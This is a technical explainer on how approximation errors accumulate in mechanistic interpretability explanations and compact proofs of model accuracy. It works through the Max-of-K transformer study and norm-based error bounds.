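# Error Propagation in Interpretability Explanations Composed of Many Approximations

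## Explanations as approximations of network components

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, based on its weights and internal activity. Its explanations are usually approximations. A researcher replaces a component that is too complicated to understand directly with a simpler one, checks that the replacement behaves almost the same way, and moves on to the next component.

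An explanation that replaces parts of a network with approximations can be accurate in every piece and still not support a proof about the whole network. Each replacement introduces a small error, which later computations can enlarge, and errors from different pieces can add up or cancel. A proof that uses only the size of each error must allow for all of them adding up, which can make the bound too loose to be useful. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) reports this problem in a one-layer network trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, where the provable error bound for one product of matrices was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) similarly reports informative bounds within a single layer of a small language model, but none for the full model.

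### Components and their replacements

A neural network is a chain of functions. If $f^1, \dots, f^N$ are its layers, the output on an input $x$ is $f^N(\cdots f^2(f^1(x))\cdots)$. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each position separately.

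A component is one weight matrix or layer that an explanation simplifies. Explanations often replace a weight matrix with a low-rank matrix, described below. They may replace an MLP with a transcoder, a second network trained to give the same output while using only a few of its many internal units at a time. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder approximates the residual stream using a short list of active features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calls such approximations "interpretable replacement networks". It points out that when researchers report that a neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, they have often observed this in the replacement rather than in the model.

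Ladner and Althoff also certify the replacements separately. For a given layer and a set of possible inputs to it, they prove that the outputs of the MLP and its transcoder differ by at most some number $\delta$ in each coordinate. Their verification software does not yet scale to a whole language model, so they construct a new input set at each layer instead of carrying one set through from the start. This gives a separate bound for each layer, but no theorem that combines the bounds.

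The remainder is what is left of a component after subtracting the explained part. The accumulated error is the difference between the network's output and the output of the whole composed explanation. The difficulty is inferring the size of the accumulated error from the sizes of the remainders.

### Splitting a matrix and measuring what is left

The standard tool for pulling a simple part out of a matrix is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size:

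$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\mathsf T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\mathsf T} + \cdots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots \ge 0.$$

A rank-one matrix is a column times a row, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. The vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_i$. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. Here is a small case:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5.1 & 4.9\\ 4.9 & 5.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 5\\ 5 & 5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.1 & -0.1\\ -0.1 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

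The singular values are 10 and 0.2. The matrix stretches the vector $(1,1)$ tenfold and shrinks $(1,-1)$ to a fifth of its length. Dropping the last matrix leaves a rank-one approximation, and the dropped matrix is the remainder.

*Randomized Algorithms for Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Decompositions* (2025) notes that keeping the first $r$ terms of an SVD gives the best possible approximation of rank $r$, a result known as the Eckart–Young theorem. The error is commonly measured in one of two norms. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is also the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, give the exact truncation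 error as $\sigma_{r+1}$ in the spectral norm and $\sqrt{\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \cdots}$ in the Frobenius norm. A matrix therefore has an accurate low-rank approximation exactly when its trailing singular values are small.

In the example, the spectral and Frobenius norms of the remainder both equal 0.2 because only one singular value is left. The Frobenius norm is much larger than the spectral norm when many singular values have similar sizes. The identity matrix has spectral norm 1 at any size, but its Frobenius norm grows from 1.41 with 2 rows to 10 with 100 rows. The Frobenius norm takes little compute because it is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

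For a network that picks the highest-scoring answer, the row difference, which is the largest gap between two entries in the same row, is a more useful measure of error than either norm, because an error that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the choice. In the example, the row difference is $5.1 - 4.9 = 0.2$ for the original matrix, 0.2 for the remainder and 0 for the rank-one part. The truncation therefore keeps 99.96% of the squared Frobenius norm but loses all the differences between entries in the same row. Whether an approximation counts as accurate depends on what the rest of the network does with it. The row difference is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the spectral norm, a bound that Gross and colleagues use. It holds because subtracting one entry of a row from another amounts to multiplying the matrix by a vector that holds a 1, a −1 and zeros, which has length $\sqrt{2}$.

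A network also has functions between its matrices that are not themselves matrices, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much they can amplify an error, as the spectral norm does for a matrix. It is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The function $3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3. The rectifier (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, has constant 1. The function $x^2$ has no finite constant over all numbers, but its constant is 2 if $x$ stays between −1 and 1. The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, which is 10 in the example. An error of size 0.1 that enters a function with constant $K$ comes out with size at most $0.1K$, and it may come out much smaller. The example matrix multiplies an error along $(1,1)$ by 10 but an error along $(1,-1)$ by only 0.2.

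The Eckart–Young theorem applies to one matrix at a time, so it does not guarantee that multiplying the best approximations of two matrices gives a good approximation of their product. Take the diagonal matrices with entries $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$. Their best rank-one approximations have diagonals $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each with an error of 0.1 in the spectral norm. The true product has diagonal $(0.1, 0.1)$, but the product of the two approximations is zero. The composed explanation loses everything even though each approximation is the best available, so a worst-case allowance for error is justified.

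### Guarantees and compact proofs

A guarantee about a model, in the form Gross and colleagues use, is a lower bound on its average score over a stated distribution of inputs. Let $\mathcal M$ be the model, $\mathcal D$ a distribution of inputs $t$ with correct labels $l$, and $f$ a scoring rule. For accuracy, $f$ is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The guarantee is the statement

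$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal D}\,\big[f(l, \mathcal M(t))\big] \ge b$$

for some definite number $b$. The distribution matters: a model that is right on 99% of random inputs may fail on every input an adversary would choose. Other researchers ask for a different kind of guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits, meaning small sub-networks responsible for a behaviour, and prove that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous region of inputs. That covers every input in the region, where a bound on average accuracy allows some failures.

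Two extreme proofs are always available. The brute-force proof is to run the model on every possible input and count the correct answers. It is exact, since $b$ then equals the true average, but the computation quickly becomes infeasible as inputs get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{47}$ inputs of length ten. The other extreme is to note that accuracy is never below 0%. This requires no computation, but it gives a vacuous bound, meaning one that is true but too weak to be useful.

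A compact proof lies between the two. Checking it takes much less computation than running the model on every input, and its bound may still be informative. Gross and colleagues first prove a theorem that a certain procedure, applied to the weights of any model of the given design, returns a number no higher than that model's true average score. They then run the procedure on a specific model to complete the proof. Because the theorem is short, they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They measure tightness by dividing the bound $b$ by the true score.

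Low-rank approximation is useful here because it saves operations. Multiplying a vector by a full 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes a million multiplications, while a rank-one matrix, stored as a column and a row, takes 2,000. The remainder has full rank, or close to it, so handling it exactly would take as many operations as before. The proof must instead use a bound on the remainder's size that takes few operations to compute.

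One reason to seek compact proofs of a model's accuracy is that some people want a theorem, whereas testing on a random sample gives a good estimate but only a statistical one. Gross and colleagues also present compact proofs as a measure of understanding. Someone who knows how a network works should be able to skip most of the cases, and the number left over indicates how much remains unexplained. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar argument from the philosophy of science, where a good explanation compresses observations by exploiting their regularities, and they consider compact proofs a promising approach. They describe two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at mutually inconsistent mechanisms, both apparently valid. Proofs offer one way to choose between such explanations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites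 earlier work on networks that learned group operations (a kind of abstract multiplication), in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

### Proof as the worst possible ablation

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation. They replace the part of the network that the explanation leaves out with something neutral, such as zero, the part's average value, or its value on a random input, and check whether performance drops. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained part takes whatever values hurt performance most.

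Suppose the explained part of a hypothetical network gives the right answer a 2-point lead over its nearest rival on half of all inputs (group A) and a 5-point lead on the other half (group B). The unexplained part doesn't change the lead on group A but reduces it by 3 points on group B. In the full network, the right answer therefore leads by 2 points on every input, so the network is never wrong.

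| Value given to the unexplained part | Lead on group A | Lead on group B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its true value | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Zero | 2 | 5 | 100% |
| Its average, −1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 100% |
| Its value on a random input | 2 or −1 | 5 or 2 | 75% |
| Its worst value, −3 | −1 | 2 | 50% |

Someone who knows only that the unexplained part lies between −3 and 0 can prove only 50% accuracy. To prove 100%, they would have to show that the loss of 3 points never falls on group A. That depends on how the two parts of the network fit together, which can't be determined from the size of each part. Checking inputs individually could establish it but would lengthen the proof. Gross and colleagues instead use one worst-case value for a whole group of inputs, which shortens the proof but loosens the bound.

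Zero ablation and mean ablation give the right accuracy here, but only by luck. If the 3-point loss had fallen on group A, the real network would have been wrong half the time, and both ablations would still have given an accuracy of 100%.

### Two small errors

Numerical analysts measure how far a bound overshoots with the effectivity index, which is the estimated or proven error divided by the true error. A perfect estimate scores 1, and a guaranteed upper bound never scores below 1. *A posteriori error analysis, Pod-Deim reduced order geometrically parametrized models* (2026) says Babuška and Rheinboldt introduced the index in 1978 for the finite element method, a way of solving physical equations approximately on a mesh. The demand for compactness has a counterpart in that field. *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations* (2021) requires an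 estimate to take little computation, because if it needs a large global computation, one might as well solve the original problem again on a finer mesh.

A guarantee can hold even when the index is high. If the right answer leads by 2 points and the true error is 0.1, a proven error bound of 1.9 (an index of 19) still certifies the answer, but a bound of 2.1 (an index of 21) does not. A small rise in the index can therefore cause a sudden drop in an accuracy bound.

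Two multiplications are enough to produce a large index. Let a network multiply its input by 10.1 and then by 9.9, and let the explanation be "multiply by 10, twice". The remainders are 0.1 and −0.1, each 1% of the explained part. On the input 1 the network gives 99.99, the explanation gives 100, and the accumulated error is 0.01. Written out, with $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the remainders,

$$(10 + e_1)(10 + e_2) - 100 = 10e_1 + 10e_2 + e_1e_2 = 1 - 1 - 0.01.$$

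The second multiplication enlarges the first error from 0.1 to 1, and the second error, acting on a value of about 10, cancels that 1. Someone who knows only that neither remainder exceeds 0.1 in size can't rule out that both equal 0.1, in which case the network gives $10.1^2 = 102.01$. The best error bound they can prove is therefore 2.01, and the effectivity index is 201.

The provable error grows with the length of the chain. With a hundred multiplications, each off by at most 1%, it is 170% of the explanation's answer. If each error is a full 1% and the signs alternate, the actual error is only about 0.5%. Finding the actual error requires multiplying everything out, which is easy for plain numbers such as 10.1 and 9.9, but for matrices it takes the computation that a compact proof is supposed to avoid.

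## Small errors and vacuous bounds in the Max-of-K transformer

Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in a network small enough to run on every possible input, so they knew exactly how loose each proof's bound was. The task, Max-of-K, is to read K whole numbers and output the largest. They mostly used K = 4, the longest input for which the brute-force proof was practical, and numbers from 0 to 63, which gives $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 models, each from a different random seed (the number that determines a computer's random choices). Each model trained on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5% of the total. Over all inputs, the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

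### How the models find the largest number

Each model has one attention layer with a single head, and a residual stream 32 numbers wide. It has no MLP and no layer normalization, a rescaling step found in most transformers. The input is four tokens, each a whole number from 0 to 63. The head computes an attention score for each token. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head uses these weights to average information from the four tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream at the last position. A final matrix converts the residual stream at that position into a score for each of the 64 possible answers.

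The model has three paths, each a product of matrices. The query-key (QK) circuit sets the attention scores. The output-value (OV) circuit determines how attending to a token changes the answer scores. The direct path carries the last token to the output, bypassing the attention head.

Gross and colleagues studied these paths in one model and then confirmed their reading with statistics on all 151. They found that the head attends to larger tokens and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a token by 1 raises its attention score by 1.236 on average, which makes its weight about 3.4 times as large relative to the others. In the OV circuit, attending to a token raises that token's own answer score by about 22 points more than it raises the average other score. The copying is unreliable only for tokens below about 7, and almost no input consists entirely of those. Little else in the model affects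 the answer. Entries in the direct path are only about 2.5 points in size, and setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### A query-key product that is almost rank one

The attention scores between tokens come from a product of four matrices:

$$E_q\,Q\,K^{\mathsf T}\,\bar E^{\mathsf T}.$$

$E_q$ and $\bar E$ each have 64 rows, one per token, and 32 columns. Each row is the vector that represents a token plus a vector for position. $E_q$ is for the query, the token in the last position, and $\bar E$ is for the keys, the tokens that the query attends to. $Q$ and $K$ are 32 × 32 weight matrices. The product has a row for every possible query and a column for every possible key. The model divides its entries by $\sqrt{32}$ before applying softmax.

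Across the 151 models, the first singular value of this product averages about 7,800 and the second about 13. The product is therefore very close to rank one, and its one large component is easy to interpret. The query-side singular vector is nearly constant, so the attention scores hardly depend on the query token. The key-side vector rises steadily with the token's numerical value.

In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Gross said he thought that keeping only the rank-one part improves the models' performance. An ablation test would therefore reveal no problem with the explanation, but a proof still has to show that the remainder can't do harm.

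The obvious way to show this is to multiply the four matrices together, subtract the rank-one part and look at what is left. Gross agreed with Filan that the multiplication isn't that bad, even in a large network. The problem arises when there are nonlinear functions between the matrices, because one then has to consider all the ways those functions might interact, which amounts to running the model on every input. A method that never multiplies the matrices out might avoid this, and such methods can be tested on the toy model, where the true answer is still easy to compute.

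### Bounding the product of four remainders

Gross and colleagues peel the largest parts off each matrix before multiplying. They take two rank-one parts from each of $E_q$ and $\bar E$, and one from each of $Q$ and $K$. A superscript $\perp$ marks what remains:

$$E_q = E_{q,1} + E_{q,2} + E_q^{\perp}, \qquad \bar E = E_{k,1} + E_{k,2} + E_k^{\perp},$$
$$Q = Q_0 + Q^{\perp}, \qquad K = K_0 + K^{\perp}.$$

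Expanding the product gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. Of these, 35 contain at least one rank-one factor, so they have rank one themselves and take little work to compute exactly. The last is the product of the four remainders,

$$R = E_q^{\perp}\,Q^{\perp}\,(K^{\perp})^{\mathsf T}\,(E_k^{\perp})^{\mathsf T},$$

and this is the term that the proof has to bound. What matters is its row difference, because adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

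For the model trained from seed 123, which Gross and colleagues use for their detailed figures, the row difference of $R$ is just under 1.85. Before the division by $\sqrt{32}$, each step in token size adds about 1.236 × $\sqrt{32}$, or 7 points, to the explained part of the attention score, so the 63 steps from the smallest token to the largest add about 440. The remainder $R$ can shift the comparison between two tokens by about 0.4% of that. Its small row difference doesn't depend on a delicate arrangement of the weights, since random matrices with similar entries give an even smaller one, about 1.3.

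Proving that $R$ is small without multiplying it out is much harder. One bound on the row difference is $\sqrt 2$ times the spectral norm of $R$, which is its largest singular value. The norm is just under 7.6, so the bound is 10.7. An algorithm can find this norm without writing out the full 64 × 64 matrix, but it still has to combine the factors. Taken separately, the factors have spectral norms of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. The product of these norms is about 30, which gives a bound of 43.

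Frobenius norms take less computation than spectral norms but give much looser bounds. The Frobenius norm of $R$ itself is about 12, which would give a bound of 17. The norms of its four factors are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, and their product is 1,932, which gives a bound of 2,732. Multiplying the norms of the factors, instead of taking the norm of their product, makes the spectral bound four times as large and the Frobenius bound about 160 times as large, because a norm measures how much a matrix can stretch vectors but not which vectors it stretches.

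Gross and colleagues did better with an inequality about row differences. For row $r$ of a product $AB$,

$$\max_{i,j}\big[(AB)_{ri}-(AB)_{rj}\big] \;\le\; \sum_k |A_{rk}|\,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki}-B_{kj}).$$

The difference on the left is a weighted sum of the differences between columns $i$ and $j$ in each row of $B$, with the entries $A_{rk}$ as weights. The right-hand side instead uses the two columns that differ most in each row, so it cannot be smaller. Suppose the row of $A$ is $(1, 1)$ and $B$ has rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The product is $(1, 1)$, whose row difference is 0. Each row of $B$ has a row difference of 1, so the inequality gives a bound of 2.

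A proof can use the inequality once or repeatedly. To use it once, the researchers divide the four factors of $R$ into two groups, multiply out each group and apply the inequality to the resulting pair of matrices. This bounds the row difference by 7.94, or by 5.67 if they first split a second part off $Q$ and $K$. To avoid multiplying any two matrices, they apply the inequality repeatedly, one matrix at a time. The bound then uses the absolute value of every entry in the first three matrices, so positive and negative terms no longer cancel and the bound rises to 97.06.

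The table compares these methods for seed 123. The effectivity index is the bound divided by 1.85. The table also shows how computation grows with the vocabulary size $v$ and the width $d$. The last column gives the smallest gap between two tokens at which the bound guarantees that the larger token gets more attention, counting 7 points per step.

| Method | Bound on row difference | Effectivity index | Computation | Token gap |
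|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (true value) | 1.85 | 1 | $v^2d$ | 1 |
| Multiply out two groups, then use the inequality once | 5.67 | 3.1 | $vd^2$ | 1 |
| Spectral norm of the product | 10.7 | 5.8 | $vd^2$ | 2 |
| Product of the four spectral norms | 43 | 23 | $vd^2$ | 7 |
| Use the inequality repeatedly | 97.06 | 52 | $vd$ | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 1,477 | $vd$ | none |

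In the toy model, with $v = 64$ and $d = 32$, $vd^2$ is only half of $v^2d$. The savings would be large in a bigger model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, $v^2d$ is 2.5 trillion, $vd^2$ is 50 billion and $vd$ is 50 million. The four matrices have roughly $vd$ weights, and a proof that uses every weight can hardly be shorter than that.

Among methods this short, the row-difference inequality gives by far the best bound, 97, which is 28 times smaller than the bound from Frobenius norms. It is still weak, because an error of 97 could reverse the order of any two tokens less than about 14 steps apart, while the true remainder is equivalent to about a quarter of one step. The Frobenius bound is equivalent to 390 steps, but the whole vocabulary spans only 63.

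### From attention scores to accuracy

A bound on the remainder is only one part of a proof about accuracy. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies, which differ in how they divide the inputs into cases and bound each path. The brute-force proof takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations for K = 4.

Their cubic proof, whose length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, covers only inputs with at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last and one other. The researchers prove that if the model is right on all such inputs formed from a longer list of tokens, it is also right on the full list. They also assume the worst possible order of the tokens. The proof uses little knowledge of the weights beyond the division into paths, but it takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. For longer inputs with K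 = 20, brute force would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof gives an accuracy bound of 88.4% in under two minutes.

Sub-cubic proofs can't examine every combination of three tokens. Each proof considers only inputs in which every token is either equal to the largest or smaller by at least a chosen gap, typically between 1 and 5. It counts all other inputs, about 6.9% of the total, as wrong. For the remaining inputs, it uses worst-case values for several quantities separately, even though some of those worst cases can't occur together.

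Gross and colleagues use a trick to recover part of the loss. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of $f + g$, where $f = y$, $g = -y$, and $y$ ranges from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but minimizing each term separately gives −10, because it uses $y = 0$ for $f$ and $y = 10$ for $g$. The trick avoids this by moving the average part of one term into the other before minimizing, so that the two cancel. Without it, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

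These are the average bounds across the 151 models:

| Proof strategy | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank QK | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ |
| Low-rank QK, SVD only | 28.4% | $2^{22}$ |
| Low-rank direct path | 63.3% | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank direct path, SVD only | 0.0003% | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ |
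| Quadratic QK | 31.6% | $2^{21}$ |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 28.3% | $2^{21}$ |

The low-rank QK proofs use the decomposition above and allow some multiplication of the remainders, while the quadratic proofs allow none. "SVD only" means the proof uses singular values without the row-difference inequality.

Much of the looseness comes from dividing the inputs into fewer cases, which lowers the bound from 95.3% to 70.2% before any low-rank approximation introduces a remainder. Replacing the query-key product with a low-rank part then lowers the bound by less than 3 percentage points, as long as the proof may partly multiply out the remainder. Forbidding that lowers it by another 36 points. The number of operations barely changes in a model this small, so the quadratic proof gives a looser bound in exchange for a saving that would only appear at larger sizes.

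Seed 123 gives a cleaner comparison because two of its proofs differ only in how they bound the attention remainder. Both use low-rank approximations for the QK circuit and the direct path. The bound is 63.5% with some multiplication allowed and 29.3% with the repeated inequality, although the model and its true remainder are the same.

A rough calculation shows why an attention error of 97 leads to an accuracy bound of around 30%. The largest token needs about six times as much attention as the smaller ones combined, because attending to it typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead, while attending to a smaller token can add about 43 points to a wrong answer. With an error bound of 97, that requires a gap of about 16 or 17 between the largest token and the next one down, ignoring repeats of the largest. Only about a third of inputs have such a gap. The proof counts the rest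 as failures, even though the model gets nearly all of them right.

The most extreme result in the table comes from the direct path, a product of just two matrices. Although this path barely affects the model's answers, bounding its remainder by singular values alone makes the accuracy bound vacuous, reducing the proven accuracy to $3.38 \times 10^{-6}$. That is about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, fewer than the 64 inputs that repeat a single token four times.

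### Better explanations and tighter bounds

If the looseness comes from what an explanation leaves out, models that fit the explanation more closely should get better bounds. Gross and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's bound with the ratio of the first two singular values of its query-key product, keeping the type of proof fixed. Models with a higher ratio, whose query-key product is closer to rank one, tend to have higher proven accuracy. The trend is clearest for proofs that use only singular values, where an increase of 100 in the ratio goes with an increase of about 2 percentage points in the share of the true accuracy that the proof recovers. This effect is modest, since the ratio averages about 620 and typically varies by 130 from model to model. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between models at K = 4 and between 22% and 42% in the other settings tested.

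Across different types of proof, however, those that use more knowledge of the mechanism tend to have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues measure that knowledge by counting how many numbers a proof must still fill in by looking at the model. Brute force needs $2^{30}$ of them, one for each of the 64 answer scores on each of the $64^4$ inputs. The cubic proof needs about $2^{14}$, and the shorter ones need between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$. In slides for a 2024 Topos Institute talk, *Compact Proofs*, Gross posed the puzzle of why more structure doesn't always mean a better bound. The next slide lists the row-difference figures, with 1.8 for the exact value and 97 for the repeated inequality.

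A shorter proof needs more knowledge of the mechanism, but it also discards more detail about the weights, which loosens the bound. Within one type of proof, a more faithful explanation tightens the bound, but not enough to make up for moving to a shorter type. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled.

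### How far the result extends

The evidence comes from a toy task and a network without MLPs or layer normalization. Later parts of a large network could enlarge an error in ways that don't occur in a product of four matrices. But Gross told Filan that, although he had suspected the error-bounding work was specific to Max-of-K, exactly the same work came up again in later proofs about networks for modular addition and group operations.

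Even for this model, Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound the OV circuit without multiplying out its matrices. Every proof strategy therefore includes a step whose computation grows as $v^2d$, so no proof is as short as the best treatment of the attention scores would allow. The word "quadratic" in the table describes only the treatment of the QK circuit and the direct path. The researchers also reason about exact real numbers but run their computations in floating-point arithmetic, and they leave it to future work to prove that rounding makes no difference.

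A short proof of a tight bound may still exist. The figure of 97 is the best result Gross and colleagues obtained from methods that treat each matrix separately, and someone who found a pattern in how the remainders fit together might do much better. They didn't find one, and the entries of all four remainders look close to normally distributed, with little visible structure. They speculate that many networks have no short, human-readable explanation for why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future proofs might have to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior.

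## Why multiplying norms overstates the error of a product

A proof that treats each matrix in a chain separately overstates the error of the product by a predictable amount. Simple algebra gives an estimate close to the overshoot that Gross and colleagues measured in Max-of-K, and it also shows what information a proof would need to avoid it.

### The standard bound

Write each component as $A_i + E_i$, where $A_i$ is the explained part and $E_i$ the remainder. For two components the accumulated error is

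$$(A_1+E_1)(A_2+E_2) - A_1A_2 = E_1A_2 + A_1E_2 + E_1E_2.$$

With $k$ components, the expansion has $2^k - 1$ terms, one for each way of choosing at least one remainder. Four components give 15 terms: four with one remainder, six with two, four with three and one with all four.

Two rules turn this expansion into a bound. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Both the spectral norm and the Frobenius norm obey them. Let $\delta_i = \|E_i\|/\|A_i\|$ be the relative error of component $i$. For two components, the rules bound the error by $(\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_1\delta_2)\,\|A_1\|\,\|A_2\|$, and the bracket equals $(1+\delta_1)(1+\delta_2) - 1$. The same steps for $k$ components give

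$$\Big\|\prod_i (A_i+E_i) - \prod_i A_i\Big\| \;\le\; \Big(\prod_i (1+\delta_i) - 1\Big)\prod_i \|A_i\|.$$

If four components each have a relative error of 1%, the bound is 4.06% of the product of the norms. Nearly all of that comes from the four terms with a single remainder, so in a short chain the relative errors roughly add. In a long chain they compound, which is how a hundred errors of 1% reached 170% in the earlier example.

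No bound that uses only the norms can be tighter, because some matrices attain this one, such as positive numbers treated as 1 × 1 matrices. But the percentage is relative to the product of the norms, which can be much larger than the norm of the product. If the explained parts nearly cancel, an error of 4% on this scale may be larger than the matrix product itself.

Bounds built from norms are in current use. Shamrai (2026), in *Low-rank approximations, perturbation bounds, and their role in model compression*, uses spectral norms to derive layer-by-layer formulas for how far pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, can change the output of a network that controls a physical system. The formulas need only the unpruned network, so an engineer can decide how much to prune before pruning.

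An appendix to *Minimal Realization Problems for Hidden Markov Models* (2014) gives a simpler version of the standard bound that holds when no remainder is larger than its explained part. This version replaces the bracket with $2^{k-1}(\delta_1 + \cdots + \delta_k)$. For four components with errors of 1%, it gives 32%, about eight times the standard bound, because the factor $2^{k-1}$ allows for remainders as large as the explained parts.

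### Using norms of partial products

A proof can do much better if it knows something about how neighbouring matrices multiply. *Mode Reduction for Markov Jump Systems* (2022) studies systems that follow one of several linear rules at each step and switch between them at random. Suppose that multiplying any $t$ of the original matrices in a row gives a norm of at most $\kappa\xi^t$, and that each remainder has norm at most $\epsilon$. A term with $i$ remainders contains at most $i+1$ unbroken runs of original matrices, so its norm is at most $\kappa^{i+1}\xi^{t-i}\epsilon^i$. Adding up all the terms with at least one remainder bounds the error by

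$$\kappa^2\, t\,\epsilon\,(\kappa\epsilon + \xi)^{t-1}.$$

The gain can be enormous. Consider

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 10\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral norm of $M$ is about 10, so multiplying norms gives a bound of more than ten billion on the norm of $M^{10}$. The actual norm is about 0.2. The large entry moves the second coordinate into the first, but nothing moves the first back into the second, so the tenfold stretch can't repeat. Changing the bottom-left entry from 0 to 0.001 moves a little of the first coordinate back into the second, and the tenth power changes by about 0.1. The standard bound on this change is about 10 million, while the bound from partial products, with $\xi = 0.75$ and $\kappa = 18$, is 0.3.

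One must first establish $\kappa$ and $\xi$, which is feasible when the same few matrices recur at every step. But the matrices in a network's chain are all different, and finding how two neighbours combine generally requires multiplying them, as Gross and colleagues did for their tighter bounds on the four remainders.

Computing most of the expansion exactly also tightens the bound. *Efficient approximations of matrix multiplication using truncated decompositions* (2025) splits each of two matrices into a few dominant rank-one parts and a remainder, then computes every product except that of the two remainders, $E_1E_2$. With relative errors of 1%, this lowers the bound from 2.01% to 0.01% of the product of the norms. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices with one dominant part each, the extra products take about 4 million operations, compared with about 2 billion for full multiplication.

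The 36-term expansion in Max-of-K extends the same idea to four matrices, so the overshoots of 23, 52 and 1,477 all come from bounding a single term, the product of the four remainders.

### Direction

How far a product of norms overshoots depends on how closely the directions of neighbouring matrices line up. For example, the rank-one matrices $uv^{\mathsf T}$ and $wz^{\mathsf T}$, where all four vectors have length 1, each have norm 1, so the product of their norms is 1. Their matrix product is $(v\cdot w)\,uz^{\mathsf T}$, and its norm is the size of $v\cdot w$, which is 1 if $v$ and $w$ are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. In 32 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{32}$, so the norm of the matrix product is typically about 0.18 rather than 1.

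For matrices that look random, this gives a definite prediction about Frobenius norms. Let $A$ have $n$ columns and $B$ have $n$ rows, with independent entries that average zero and have typical sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each entry of $AB$ is a sum of $n$ products of size about $\alpha\beta$ with random signs. Such a sum behaves like a random walk, so its typical size is $\sqrt n\,\alpha\beta$. If $A$ has $m$ rows and $B$ has $p$ columns, then

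$$\|AB\|_F \approx \sqrt{mp}\,\sqrt n\,\alpha\beta, \qquad \|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F \approx \sqrt{mp}\;n\,\alpha\beta.$$

Multiplying the norms therefore overstates the error by a factor of $\sqrt n$ at each multiplication. The product of the four remainders in Max-of-K involves three multiplications with $n = 32$, so the predicted factor is $32^{3/2}$, or about 181. The measured factor is about 160.

A bound that uses the spectral norms of the remainders overstates the error by only a factor of four, because a spectral norm limits how much a matrix can stretch any one vector. The first remainder has a Frobenius norm of about 10 and a spectral norm of about 4, so it can stretch a vector at most about fourfold, but a proof that uses only the Frobenius norm has to allow for stretching of about tenfold.

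### Sign

The repeated row-difference inequality avoids norms but discards signs. As in the random walk, a sum of $n$ terms of size $\alpha\beta$ is typically about $\sqrt n\,\alpha\beta$ when the signs are random, but about $n\,\alpha\beta$ when every term is counted as positive. Taking absolute values therefore loosens the bound by a factor of order $\sqrt n$ at each multiplication. For normally distributed entries the factor is closer to $0.8\sqrt n$, because their average absolute value is 0.8 times their standard deviation.

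For $n = 32$ this gives an estimated ratio of 4.5 per multiplication. Using the inequality once gave a bound of 7.94 on a true row difference of 1.85, a ratio of 4.3. Using it repeatedly affects three multiplications, so the estimated ratio is 4.5 cubed, or about 92 (181 without the factor of 0.8). The measured ratio is 97.06/1.85, or about 52.

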